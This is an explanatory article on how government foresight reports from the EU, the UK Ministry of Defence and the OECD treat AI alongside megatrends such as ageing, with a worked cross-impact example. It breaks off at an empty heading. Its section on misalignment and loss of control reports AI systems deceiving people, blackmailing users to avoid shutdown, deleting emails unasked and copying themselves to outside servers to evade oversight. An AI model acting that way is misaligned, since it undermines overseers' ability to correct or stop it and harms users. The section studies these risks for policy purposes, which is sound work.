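# Artificial intelligence in government foresight reports on long-term global trends

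## What is government foresight, and what are interacting megatrends?

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve decisions in the present. It does not aim to predict one future. Officials who practise it collect signs of change, judge which forces matter most, describe several worlds they could produce, and ask how today's plans would fare in each. Governments and international bodies publish the results as reports on the next five to thirty years. The reports usually cover great-power rivalry, ageing, climate change and inequality, and nearly all of them now include artificial intelligence (AI).

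### Forecasts and risk registers

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), published by the UK Government Office for Science, contrasts foresight with forecasting. Most forecasting models project historical trends forward. Analysts can vary an assumption, such as GDP growth, to get high, medium and low outcomes, but the model still rests on a fixed view of how the whole system works. This is tolerable over a short period, but over decades the system itself can change, making the forecasts less reliable. For example, a forecaster in 2018 estimating the demand for offices in 2025 could have tried different rates of employment growth, but every estimate would still have assumed that office workers travel to an office on most days.

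Practitioners often draw the difference between forecasting and foresight as a cone lying on its side. The tip is the present, a line through the middle shows what happens if current trends continue, and the cone widens because more futures become possible with time. Forecasters work close to the line, while foresight covers the rest of the cone. In *Futures and foresight*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, presents foresight as a complement to prediction.

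A risk register lists specific events, such as a flood or a cyberattack on the power grid, which officials score for likelihood and impact. This works well for known dangers that would strike on a particular day. A falling birth rate and a shift of economic power from one continent to another are gradual trends, so they don't fit this format. Foresight can still inform a register. Earlier editions of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), a long-range report for defence planners, contributed to the country's National Risk Assessment.

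### Why the reports rarely give probabilities

A scenario report normally describes four or five futures without ranking them by likelihood. The Government Office for Science explains why in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty. Analysts can calculate the odds of a risk by gathering more data, but under deep uncertainty they do not know the full range of outcomes, so a calculated probability would be falsely precise. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) likewise assign no probabilities to the four scenarios in their paper for the OECD, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which range from a halt in AI progress to a sharp acceleration. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress, and Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence too thin to rule out any of the four.

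Probabilities for the UK scenarios would be hard to interpret in any case, for two reasons. First, the future may mix elements of several scenarios or pass from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Second, the scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government, because officials are meant to test interventions against them. A scenario's probability would therefore apply only if the government did not intervene.

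A minister with one budget has to give some futures more weight than others. If the report supplies no weights, she will use her own, probably without stating them. Officials who refuse to rate how likely scenarios are often do rate trends. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, writes that the global balance of power will "almost certainly" change. The 2021 edition of the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* claims reasonable confidence in its projections for demography, environment, economics and technology, and less in those for how societies and states will respond, because human choices vary. Technology seems out of place on the first list, because everyone who will be 65 in 2040 is already alive, but forecasters have no similar basis for predicting inventions.

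### The basic terms

A hypothetical health ministry planning its hospital staff for 2040 can illustrate the main terms in roughly the order a project would use them.

- Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that are not yet established trends. The ministry's scanners might notice that two hospitals have begun to try out robots that lift patients.
- A trend is a visible or emerging pattern of events that suggests change, such as a yearly rise in the share of nurses who are over 55.
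- A megatrend is a large, slow change already under way that affects many areas of life for decades. Population ageing is one, since it alters pensions, housing and elections as well as hospitals.
- A driver of change is a force that a report treats as causing or steering several trends. Ageing is a driver for the ministry because it increases the number of patients and shrinks the supply of nurses.
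- A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose direction is unknown, and it serves as a building block for scenarios. The ministry does not know whether machines will be able to do bedside nursing by 2040.
- A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, normally without a probability. In one scenario for the ministry, robots do the lifting and washing, few nurses arrive from abroad, and hospitals compete for technicians.
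- Policy stress-testing means checking how a policy would perform in each of several scenarios. The ministry could take a plan to train more nurses and ask in which futures it would leave hospitals with too few, or with too many.

Official usage is looser than this list. The Government Office for Science calls a trend a driver once it acts on the policy area under study. In *The Megatrends Hub*, the European Commission defines megatrends as long-term driving forces and names 14 of them. The Commission lists widening inequality as a megatrend, while the Ministry of Defence counts inequality among its six drivers. The choice of label matters less than whether it implies a causal claim. Calling ageing a driver, and not just a megatrend, means asserting that it causes other changes, and a reader can ask for evidence of that.

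The simplest way to produce scenarios is to cross two critical uncertainties. In *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, the Government Office for Science uses one axis for whether the UK leads or follows in innovation and another for whether nations are open or closed, which gives four scenarios. The number of combinations grows quickly as uncertainties are added, so some teams use morphological analysis, which lists all the combinations and removes the inconsistent ones.

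### What it means for megatrends to interact

Megatrends interact when one changes the course of another. For example, as a population ages, more people retire than enter work, and employers run short of staff. In *Global Trends to 2040*, Noonan, Drozd and colleagues (2024) expect this shortage in the European Union, where they do not think immigration will make up for the shortfall in births. Employers who cannot hire have a stronger reason to automate. Automation moves income from wages to the owners of machines, and many states depend heavily on taxing wages, so revenue may fall just as an older population needs more spending on pensions and care.

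The first link is well supported, and the last is much less certain. In two of its five scenarios, the Government Office for Science describes an economy that could keep growing while tax revenues fall, if governments do not reform the economic system. But if machines only fill jobs that have no available worker, nobody loses a wage, output rises, and revenue probably rises too. Revenue is threatened when automation grows faster than the labour shortage and displaces people who would otherwise have worked. Whether automation helps or strains public finances therefore depends on how fast it advances compared with ageing, which an analyst who studied either trend alone would miss.

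Trends can also have opposing effects. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence says new technologies may increase what governments can do, while ageing populations, stretched finances and organised crime make some states more fragile. Its analysts use cross-impact analysis, which scores how strongly each trend influences every other. The National Intelligence Council instead began with structural forces such as demography, traced their effects on individuals and society, on states and on the international system, and then built scenarios. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, offers a simpler method, a half-day workshop described in *What is the Megatrends Hub*. A mixed team works through the megatrends and considers their combined effects on one policy issue.

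Breadth has a practical justification. Noonan and colleagues recall that in the years before 2020 experts had built up knowledge of geopolitical conflict and financial weakness, but the crisis then came from the health sector and spread into trade and working life. Breadth also has a weakness, because a long chain of plausible steps can sound more probable than it is. If three links are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has only about a 51% chance. The Ministry of Defence found that almost all of its 22 trends are connected in some way, so a planner learns very little from being told that two trends interact and needs to know the strength and direction of the link.

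### Two families of report

Broad trend reports treat AI as one subject among many. Three series matter most here.

- *Global Trends to 2040* comes from the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a joint project of nine EU institutions and bodies. They write for the EU's incoming leaders ahead of each five-year political cycle, and the 2024 edition, the fourth, looks 16 years ahead.
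- *Global Strategic Trends* comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house centre for concepts and doctrine. It serves long-term planners in the ministry, the rest of government and allied countries. Seven editions have appeared since 2003, or one every three to four years, and the latest looks ahead to 2055.
- *Global Trends* was the work of the US National Intelligence Council, which wrote it for each incoming administration every four years from 1997 and looked about two decades ahead. The seventh edition came out in March 2021. In August 2025 ODNI, the office of the director who oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced that it was closing the group responsible for the series.

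Other exercises deal with AI alone. The OECD's secretariat wrote its February 2026 scenarios to help governments prepare for AI progress up to 2030. They follow a 2024 OECD report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which drew on a standing group of outside experts. The OECD does not publish either on a fixed cycle. The UK's Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025, and issued a new set in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department. The new set is for policymakers in all departments and also looks ahead to 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 for each scenario.

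Over four years, AI can change a lot but demography hardly changes, so the scenarios devoted to AI can leave ageing in the background. The Government Office for Science does not include ageing among the uncertainties it varies. The broad reports look far enough ahead for ageing to matter, but they must also cover AI in 2040 or 2055, and hardly anyone would claim to know what the technology will be able to do by then. Neither family of reports is well suited to a question such as how automation and ageing will jointly affect tax revenue in 2040.

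### "Not government policy"

Nearly all these publications carry a disclaimer. The Government Office for Science prints "This is not a statement of government policy" on the pages of its scenarios. Noonan and colleagues state that their findings do not bind the EU bodies that took part. Hobbs and colleagues state that nobody should report their paper as the official view of the OECD or its members. The British and American series have similar wording.

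Such a disclaimer lets officials describe mass unemployment or a major war without committing a minister to the belief that either is coming. A scenario in a government publication is therefore evidence only that officials found a future plausible enough to plan for, not that the government expects it or has decided to do anything about it. However, in her foreword to the 2026 scenarios, the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will adopt them as a shared baseline, which gives them some standing inside government even though they are not policy.

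A disclaimer also gives authors little protection. When ODNI announced that it was closing the US group, it faulted the draft of the next *Global Trends* for poor analytic standards and for promoting a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. In making the second complaint, ODNI presumed that such a report should agree with policy, although the National Intelligence Council had expressly said that its report did not represent policy.

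### Misalignment and loss of control

Some of the reports also consider whether people could lose control of AI. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals or takes steps its operators did not intend. A mild example is an AI assistant that deletes a user's emails while tidying the inbox. The Government Office for Science also cites research in which AI systems deceived people to achieve a goal or blackmailed users to prevent a shutdown.

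Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment is not loss of control as long as operators notice the problem and can still switch the system off. In active loss of control, operators cannot switch off misaligned systems because the systems evade or resist oversight, for instance by copying themselves to an outside server. In gradual loss of control, people and institutions hand over decisions to AI systems until they have little influence left. An official who approves every recommendation from an AI system because she can no longer follow its reasoning has already given up some control in this way.

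Gradual loss of control does not require misalignment. In one Government Office for Science scenario, people lose influence as they delegate more key decisions, even if the systems remain secure. Such a loss would have no specific date or single cause, so it resembles a megatrend more than an entry in a risk register. The two forms of loss can also reinforce each other. In the office's most extreme scenario, people rubber-stamp advice they barely understand, which gives misaligned systems more room to act. The office also lists a malfunction in a system that runs critical infrastructure as a route to loss of control. This fits neither form well, because the loss is sudden and the system does not resist its operators.

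## Where do the European Union's trend reports place AI?

The European Union's two series of long-range reports are ESPAS's *Global Trends* and the Strategic Foresight Reports, which the European Commission has published in most years since 2020. Both treat AI as part of technology, which is one of ten trends in ESPAS's 2024 report and one of seven in the Commission's 2025 report. AI has become more prominent since 2024, when ESPAS did not name it in the executive summary for the incoming leaders. In November 2025 ESPAS published a separate paper on AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity.

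### How ESPAS writes a report

The nine members of ESPAS include the three institutions that make EU law (the Parliament, the Council and the Commission), the diplomatic service, the Court of Auditors and the European Investment Bank. The others are a security think tank and two advisory committees, one for regions and cities and one for employers, unions and civil society. They have worked together informally since the early 2010s. Earlier editions of *Global Trends* came out in 2015 and 2019.

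Noonan and colleagues, a drafting team of six, wrote the 2024 report with help from a larger group of officials. They drew on the proceedings of ESPAS's annual conferences and on published sources, including work by EU bodies, national governments, universities and think tanks. They also added short boxes, headed "On the horizon", from ESPAS's horizon scanning. They describe no survey or model of their own, so the reliability of the report's claims about AI depends on the publications it cites.

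The nine members chose the ten topics together for their relevance to the EU. Noonan and colleagues say they did not aim for deep or complete analysis, and each chapter runs to a few pages. The text also had to be acceptable to all nine institutions, which probably favours open questions over firm judgements.

### Ten trends and one template

AI comes up in seven of the ten chapters, usually in a sentence or two.

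| Trend | What the chapter has on AI |
|---|---|
| Geopolitics | AI will change how states conduct diplomacy and war |
| Economic growth | Far-reaching effects on education, and economic effects well beyond the labour market |
| Demography | Nothing |
| Environment | Nothing |
| Energy transition | Nothing |
| Equality | AI and biotechnology could make extremes of wealth worse |
| Technology | The main treatment |
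| Health | Machine learning can speed up diagnosis and the search for therapies |
| Life and work | AI creates and destroys jobs, and changes how people work and learn |
| Democracy | Misuse of AI could undermine public debate, while technology could also make government more open |

Every chapter has three parts, which cover what the authors observe today, the key uncertainties towards 2040, and what the trend could mean for the EU. The chapter on "technological convergence and acceleration" discusses AI using this structure.

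Noonan and colleagues observe that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months. They think AI could raise productivity and help the green transition, and that generative AI, which produces text and images, could be working with people as a peer by about 2040. The risks they describe include misuse by criminals and hostile states, a weaker ability to tell what is true, and the energy that new technologies need. The digital sector already uses 5% to 9% of the world's electricity. They give one sentence to an "extreme risk" of AI taking over.

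The part on uncertainties covers whether technology will do more good or harm to the economy, democracy, security and people's health. It also covers the power of large technology companies. Noonan and colleagues argue that many new technologies will serve as infrastructure, like roads and power lines, but that private companies will develop, own and control them. Governments would then depend on firms that they find hard to regulate and that already influence how people communicate, spend and vote.

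The EU's trend reports estimate that Europe accounts for almost 20% of global research and development, scientific publications and patents. It is weaker at turning research into businesses. The reports reproduce a comparison by the consultancy McKinsey in which Europe leads in only two of ten broad technologies (new materials and clean technology) and trails in applied AI. The US provides more than 60% of the funding for deep tech (companies built on advanced science and engineering), compared with 14% from Europe and 12% from China. Dependence on foreign AI companies is therefore a more serious worry for the EU than for the US, where most big AI companies are based.

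### "The biggest disruptor since the EU was founded"

The 2024 report's strongest statement on AI is that the spread of generative AI could be "the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded". Noonan and colleagues point to its potential impact on skills and education, the economy and the welfare state. The statement appears in the part on uncertainties, and they do not say whether the disruption would be good or bad on balance. Their only source for the claim is a 2023 publication by the European Internet Forum, a Brussels forum on digital policy.

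Of the three reasons, skills get the most support from the rest of the report. In the chapter on work, Noonan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in jobs highly exposed to AI. Exposed jobs include those that AI could make more productive, so these figures are not estimates of job losses. Noonan and colleagues add that automation has so far eliminated more semi-skilled jobs than low-skilled or high-skilled ones, and that estimates of future job losses and gains vary widely.

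The economic case is much less developed. The chapter on growth deals mostly with trade, energy costs and public debt, and refers readers to a book for the economic effects of AI. Nobody explains how AI would affect the welfare state, for instance by reducing revenue from taxes on wages. Noonan and colleagues attribute the strain on public finances to ageing, defence and the green transition.

One chart in the 2024 report conflicts with its single sentence about possibly the biggest disruption in the EU's history. The chart uses a 2019 Commission study to project employment by occupation up to 2030, assuming "no significant disruption by new technologies". That assumption was reasonable in 2019, but the report still relied on it in 2024.

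It seems fair to say in the report's defense that ChatGPT was only 17 months old, that there was hardly any good evidence, and that an official report did well to raise the possibility at all. But a leader who took the sentence seriously would want to know what to do differently, and would look for that in the closing chapter.

### From trends to strategic choices

In the closing chapter Noonan and colleagues turn the trends into questions for the incoming EU leadership, grouped into five areas.

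- **Geopolitics:** how can the EU act with partners where possible and alone where necessary?
- **Environment:** how can the green transition be both effective and fair, and which trade-offs will that take?
- **Economics:** how much economic risk should the EU accept in exchange for more geopolitical and technological sovereignty, and does its economic model need a major overhaul?
- **Technology:** how can EU rules encourage innovation while guarding against harm?
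- **Social solidarity:** how can the EU widen opportunities and prevent society from fragmenting, and could social protection weaken anti-democratic tendencies?

The questions come from interactions between trends, which Noonan and colleagues describe in prose. For example, climate change makes food less secure, drives people to move and increases inequality. These effects destabilise regions, and instability makes it harder to deal with climate change. If ageing creates a large demand for migrant workers, this will affect fields from welfare to security policy.

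Unlike the UK Ministry of Defence, which uses cross-impact analysis, Noonan and colleagues do not score the links. They also do not test their strategic choices in scenarios, although they cite a set that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2023 on the EU's standing in the world in 2040. They cite it for the expectation of "permanent instability".

A busy commissioner can read prose, and nine institutions can agree on a question more easily than on a number, but prose also lets authors overlook a link between trends. A team that fills in a cross-impact table has to enter something in the cell for AI and ageing, even if it is a zero. Noonan and colleagues expect the EU to have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023, and they propose bringing more people into work. If labour market participation in every country matched that of the three best-performing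 countries for each sex, the workforce would gain 17.3 million women and 8.8 million men. The chapter on ageing does not discuss whether machines could do some of the work, and the chapter on energy does not discuss the electricity that AI needs.

The closing chapter mentions AI once, under technology, as an example of advances that are "disruptive, exponential and all-encompassing". Noonan and colleagues ask there what the EU should regulate, how, and who should do it. They suspect that the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies worldwide to adopt EU rules to gain access to its market, may be fading. They also ask how far the EU should pick winning companies, and who should pay for more research.

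The area of social solidarity covers pensions, healthcare costs, wages and insecure work, but not AI. So although the welfare state was one of the three reasons for calling generative AI a historic disruptor, the questions about the welfare state do not mention AI. The leaders of 2024 learned from this report that AI raises a problem of regulation, but not that it might change how the EU pays for pensions.

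### ESPAS returns to AI in November 2025

ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040* has a narrower subject and used more varied methods. The ESPAS steering group commissioned the paper. Experts from the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors reviewed the literature, held a foresight workshop with outside specialists and interviewed senior experts. They also put questions to AI models that the Joint Research Centre manages, but the paper does not mark which passages draw on the answers.

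They warn early on that 2040 is "quite distant" for such fast-moving fields and that many of their projections hold only for the next couple of years. So the date in the title is partly a convention of the series.

The paper opens by restating the 2024 claim. ESPAS now says its earlier report "found" that AI could be the biggest technological disruptor for Europe since the Second World War. The original sentence was about generative AI rather than AI as a whole. It compared generative AI with disruptions of every kind, which would include the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while the new version compares AI only with other technologies. The original also counted from the founding of the EU, which could mean the 1950s or 1993, rather than from the war. Overall, the new claim is easier to defend because AI no longer has to be more disruptive than the pandemic. However, "found" is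 too strong for a possibility that the 2024 report took from another organisation's publication.

#### The links missing in 2024

ESPAS now connects AI with ageing. AI could ease Europe's labour shortage by making workers more efficient or by replacing some of them, starting with simpler jobs. Employers already advertise fewer of certain entry-level jobs. ESPAS thinks political choices will decide which effect is stronger in Europe. This is an improvement on 2024, but ESPAS still says only that the two trends interact and doesn't estimate how many of the 17 million missing workers AI could replace.

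The paper also cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres' electricity use will grow from 425 terawatt-hours in 2024 to more than 945 in 2030. Gas and coal will supply much of the increase in the next few years, so data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will more than double by 2030. The 2024 report presented AI as helping the green transition, but the newer figures suggest that it will also hinder it, at least until there is enough cleaner power to meet demand.

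On the welfare state, ESPAS expects that if AI replaces workers on a large scale, wealth will go disproportionately to those who control the technology. It rejects the idea that people could then live on a universal income and devote themselves to creative work. One reason it gives is that AI would sooner or later take over creative work too, but this is weak, since people still play chess although computers play it better. Its other reason, that people need work to feel purposeful and competent, is stronger. ESPAS also writes that AI could change Europe's social contract, the understanding of what citizens owe the state and can expect from it. Its source is again the European Internet Forum, so this part of the argument still relies on few sources.

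Its discussion of economic growth misstates one estimate. ESPAS quotes McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add 6.1 to 7.9 trillion dollars a year to the world economy, or 5.4% to 7% of global GDP. It contrasts this with a "more moderate" figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which it gives as 1% to 1.8% in annual growth for the US over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate was for the total gain over the ten years. Extra growth of 1% to 1.8% every year would make an economy about 10% to 20% larger after a decade, which is more than McKinsey's estimate. The two estimates are in fact far apart, and a finance ministry planning for 2040 would reach very different conclusions depending on which it believed.

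#### Dependence on foreign AI

Most of the paper is about the EU's place in a technological race between the US and China. According to ESPAS, in 2025 the US had 85% of the world's commercially available AI capacity and China about 10%. The EU had 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 54 in the US and 32 in China. None of the leading global AI companies was European, though the EU was strong in research and in specialised AI for industry.

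In 2024 ESPAS's concern about dependence was mainly that private companies would own essential technology. It is now also concerned that these companies are foreign and that their products may carry values that conflict with European law, for instance on hate speech. It also expects many poorer countries to choose Chinese models, because these are openly available, cheap to run and easy to adapt. European diplomats who offer such countries help with digital infrastructure could then end up promoting American or Chinese products, for lack of European ones.

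The paper's strategic choices are mostly recommendations, whereas the 2024 report sets out choices without advocating any. ESPAS wants the EU to build up a deep market for risk capital, secure its supplies of chips and cloud computing, and move quickly to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. It thinks the EU should not give up on general-purpose AI and could try to catch up through smaller open models trained on limited amounts of good data. It regards AI more capable than any human as avoidable and calls for international cooperation on it. It also names loss of control over AI as an existential risk.

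The advice would be easier to assess if ESPAS had built scenarios. It notes that experts disagree about when AI will match people at every intellectual task, with some expecting this within two or three years and others in a decade or later. A plan to catch up with small models might work well if progress is slow and fail if it is fast, so it would have been worth testing the plan against both. The first source in the paper's endnotes is a set of five scenarios for advanced AI by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. ESPAS cites it to support the claim that those who control the most advanced technologies can concentrate power on an unprecedented scale, which will affect the economic security of others, but a set of scenarios cannot establish this.

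### The Commission's own reports

The European Commission is a member of ESPAS but also publishes its own Strategic Foresight Reports. These are official communications to the Parliament and the Council, so they carry more authority than an ESPAS report. The Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) came out in September, two months before the ESPAS paper. Its theme is resilience, by which the Commission means preparing for shocks and changing before they happen, as well as recovering afterwards. The report drew on recent EU strategies, a public call for evidence, and consultations with ESPAS, think tanks and member states.

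Çağ University's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report published by the European Commission has been released* lists the report's seven megatrends: a shifting world order, a changing security paradigm, climate change and environmental degradation, accelerating technological change, demographic imbalances, rising inequality and threats to democracy. AI has no separate heading here either. In the text, the European Commission discusses security, the international order and climate as global developments, but puts technology among the challenges specific to the EU. This placement is odd because the Commission describes technology as affecting "every domain of human activity".

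In the European Commission's 2025 foresight report, the chapter on trends and challenges covers AI mostly in one dense paragraph, although *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, has frontier AI in its headline. The Commission calls AI a force multiplier because it could give ordinary users abilities that only governments or experts used to have, including advanced bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous surveillance. This warning is more definite than the one ESPAS gave in 2024, which mentioned only misuse by "malign actors". The Commission's source is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei is well placed to know what the models can do, but he also sells them, so a public body might have looked for a second source.

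The same paragraph makes a stronger claim about corporate power than the 2024 report does. The Commission writes that a few global companies now influence research agendas and government policy so much that the line between commercial and public actors has blurred. Elsewhere it notes that three American companies control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. It defends a European model of innovation based on ethical rules, as distinct from the market-driven American and state-driven Chinese models, but concedes that this approach can hold back innovation.

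The Commission concludes from this that AI "calls for urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes". This demand is stronger than any in the 2024 report, but the Commission did not carry out that reflection in the same document, which it describes as a transitional edition. It promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026 onwards. It also discussed ageing and AI separately. In its passage on demography, it expects a shrinking workforce to strain public budgets and reduce revenue from taxes on labour, but it does not consider whether automation would make this better or worse.

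The Commission announced the 2026 report on 11 December 2025 and took comments until 22 January 2026, according to *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. The announced subject is how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world, with an emphasis on geopolitics. AI fits this subject as a source of power and dependence, but its effects on jobs and pensions, which the EU's foresight has so far examined least, fit less well.

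Some of the people the EU consults are interested in more extreme futures. In Malmö University's *The future of the EU, our species, and an AI overload*, the academic Strange describes a foresight workshop where AI was a recurring theme. Some groups expected sharper rivalry between the US and China, others expected some kind of AI overlord, and Strange's own group worked on how to improve humanity's chances of survival.

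Outside its foresight reports, the European Commission has begun to treat AI as a present danger. The opening of its *Commission work programme 2027*, published in November 2026, lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the things Europeans have already witnessed, along with Russian attacks on EU soil, surging energy prices, drought and wildfires.

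## How does the UK Ministry of Defence weigh AI against other trends?

In *Global Strategic Trends*, the UK Ministry of Defence lists growing dependence on AI as one of 22 trends. It treats AI mainly as a source of power for the states and companies that lead in it. Unlike ESPAS, the ministry rated its trends for impact and for how strongly they influence one another, but it published the results only as two charts, without the scores behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it weighed AI against ageing or climate change. Its five scenarios are about who will dominate the world order, and none mentions AI.

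### How the ministry wrote the report

The series goes back to a 1998 defence review, which called for a dedicated team to consider the future role of the armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition on 27 September 2024. It has 456 pages, looks ahead to 2055, and is accompanied by a 48-page summary.

The ministry's Futures Team, which included officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden, first studied nine regions and five "shared spaces" (the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace). It then compared the trends it found there to identify global trends. The project produced more than 60 research papers and involved 47 academic institutions and over 10,000 people. The team also used AI to review the literature and tried out large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text), always checking their results.

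Most of the 20 main chapters are about places, and this geographic approach suits subjects such as water and borders better than it suits AI. One of the other chapters covers AI along with energy, transport, manufacturing, medicine and several other technologies, and its section on AI is about four pages long.

### Six drivers and 22 trends

The UK Ministry of Defence names six drivers of change and connects them to 22 trends. The table lists each trend with the driver whose description covers it and keeps the ministry's numbers.

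| Driver of change | Underlying trends |
|---|---|
| Global power competition | (1) Rivalry between powers becomes more common; (2) companies and other non-state groups take the lead in space exploration; (3) extremists and organised criminals can do more harm |
| Demographic pressures | (20) Population growth slows, and some regions shrink; (21) the average age rises; (22) Asia's middle class grows |
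| Climate change and pressure on the environment | (4) Weather becomes more extreme and seas rise; (5) pollution and degradation increase; (6) food and water become less secure; (7) new regions and resources open up |
| Technological advances and connectivity | (8) Societies and economies become more automated and more dependent on AI; (9) companies and states compete harder for a technological edge; (10) digital connectivity and the value of data increase |
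| Economic transformation and energy transition | (11) Asia's relative economic influence grows; (12) geopolitical competition slows trade; (13) big corporations gain power; (14) demand for energy and natural resources rises; (15) the world relies less on fossil fuels |
| Inequality and pressure on governance | (16) Migration increases; (17) politics and society become more polarised; (18) several kinds of stress weigh on traditional government at once; (19) inequality grows |

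Trend 8 is about how much people rely on AI, not how capable it becomes. If AI progress stopped, the trend could still continue for decades as hospitals, factories and armies adopted what already exists. Trend 8 also includes older kinds of automation, such as industrial robots, so the ministry might have rated AI alone quite differently.

Some of the other trends also depend on AI. In trend 9, the race for technological leadership, the ministry lists AI among the technologies at the forefront, along with robotics, quantum computing and bioengineering. As part of trend 13, it expects technology firms to become more dominant among the world's biggest companies. AI therefore has more weight in the report than one trend in 22, though nobody has calculated the total.

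Alongside the drivers, the ministry describes five "core contradictions", pairs of opposing developments happening at the same time. The world is becoming both more interconnected and more fragmented. States cooperate while confronting each other. Innovation continues while progress against poverty stalls. Authoritarian rule is growing, as is the demand for transparency. States are taking on stronger roles while becoming less able to perform them.

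The ministry does not name AI in any of the five, though AI could easily contribute to both sides of several. For example, a government chatbot that answers questions in forty languages makes the state more useful to its citizens but also gives the state a record of what each has asked.

### What the ministry expects from AI

In the technology chapter, the ministry is optimistic about what AI can do but worries that the rules for it are developing too slowly. It expects personalised media, health care and education, and warns about biased algorithms, faked videos and the manipulation of voters. Generative AI may raise productivity while reducing the need for employees. A rapid roll-out of automation could cause large-scale unemployment in some sectors and, if governments handle it badly, instability.

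The dates in this chapter are its weakest part. The ministry thinks that by 2055 AI may be helping to break down language barriers, although people were already using machine translation every day in 2024. It predicts that AI will surpass humans on image-based tasks by 2030, but it cites a news item about GPT-3, a text-only model, matching college students at reasoning. It considers AI that writes its own code plausible "in the longer term", but two years later AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

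The chapter on conflict is better, perhaps because the ministry knows more about the subject. It describes specific mechanisms that planners can examine, which are more useful to them than the ministry's general statement that new technology will reach "virtually every area of human endeavour". The ministry argues that countries with slow or negative population growth may need autonomous weapons and vehicles to make up for a shortage of recruits. It expects AI to help small groups gather and analyse intelligence that only states could once obtain, which would make it harder for an army to hide its plans. It also expects convincing fakes to make international crises harder to manage, since governments would have less control over what their own citizens believe.

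### The chart of impact against uncertainty

The UK Ministry of Defence charted all 22 trends by their impact on global security and the uncertainty about how they will turn out. It advises planners to pay particular attention to the outliers. When a trend has a large impact, planners need to prepare for it directly if there is little uncertainty, or monitor it closely and make plans that work in more than one future if there is a lot.

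The ratings come from the ministry's regional and thematic analysis and from its contacts in a worldwide network of "strategy and foresight practitioners". They specialise in thinking about the future, but not necessarily in AI. The ministry describes the ratings as subjective.

The ministry does not state how many of the 10,000 people who had some part in the project gave ratings. The axes run from "lower" to "high" without numbers, and the ministry does not publish scores for any trend. It also does not comment in the text on where trend 8 falls or why.

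For AI, the spread of opinion would be especially useful. Suppose half the raters thought AI would transform global security and half thought people were exaggerating its importance. Their average rating would be the same as for a trend everyone considered moderately important, but a planner should treat the two cases very differently.

The chart rates trends by their impact on global security, which suits a defence ministry, but other departments should not treat it as a general ranking of what matters. If automation cut tax revenue across Europe without causing conflict, it could have a low impact on global security and still be a finance ministry's biggest problem.

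### Cross-impact analysis, with an invented example

The second tool is cross-impact analysis. The example below uses fictional scores, not the ministry's, for three trends: dependence on AI, rivalry between great powers, and inequality. Scorers rate how strongly the trend in each row influences the trend in each column, from 0 (no influence) to 3 (strong influence).

| Influence of the row on the column | AI dependence | Rivalry | Inequality | Outgoing total |
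|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dependence | – | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| Rivalry | 3 | – | 1 | **4** |
| Inequality | 0 | 1 | – | **1** |
| Incoming total | **3** | **3** | **4** | |

A trend's outgoing total measures how much it influences the others. AI dependence has the highest (5), followed by rivalry (4) and inequality (1). A trend's incoming total measures how much the others influence it. Inequality has the highest (4), and the other two have 3 each. In this imaginary world, inequality is mostly an effect of the other trends, so an official who wanted to reduce it should look closely at AI dependence and rivalry.

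The table also shows indirect effects. Rivalry scores only 1 for its direct influence on inequality. But rivalry strongly increases dependence on AI (a score of 3), because states that fear falling behind adopt AI faster, and dependence on AI strongly increases inequality (also 3). Multiplying these two scores gives 9 for the indirect path, so rivalry makes this world less equal mainly by increasing dependence on AI.

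The indirect effect is three times as strong as the direct effect, although its raw score is nine times as high. The raw scores are on different scales, because a path with two steps can score up to 9 and a single link only up to 3. Dividing every score in the table by 3 before multiplying the steps puts both effects on a scale from 0 to 1, where the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is about 0.33.

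The table also contains a loop in which rivalry increases dependence on AI (3) and dependence on AI increases rivalry (2), giving a combined score of 3 × 2 = 6. Each trend can therefore keep accelerating the other, which the totals do not show. Inequality has no direct influence on AI dependence but affects it through rivalry (1 × 3 = 3).

#### Limits of the method

Small changes in the scores can change the results. If the scorers gave AI's influence on inequality a 2 instead of a 3, AI dependence would tie with rivalry for the highest outgoing total, and the indirect effect of rivalry on inequality would fall from 9 to 6. Multiplying the scores also assumes that a 3 is three times as strong as a 1, which the scorers may not have intended.

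The method scores trends only in pairs, so it can't record the combined effect of two trends, such as that of automation and ageing on tax revenue. Each pair also gets a single score however far a trend goes, although an economy might cope well with automating 5% of its jobs and badly with automating 30%. The scores leave out timing too, although rivalry can raise military spending on AI within a year and ageing takes decades to change a workforce. Unless the scorers add a plus or minus sign, a 3 could mean that one trend strongly increases another or strongly reduces it.

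#### The ministry's own version

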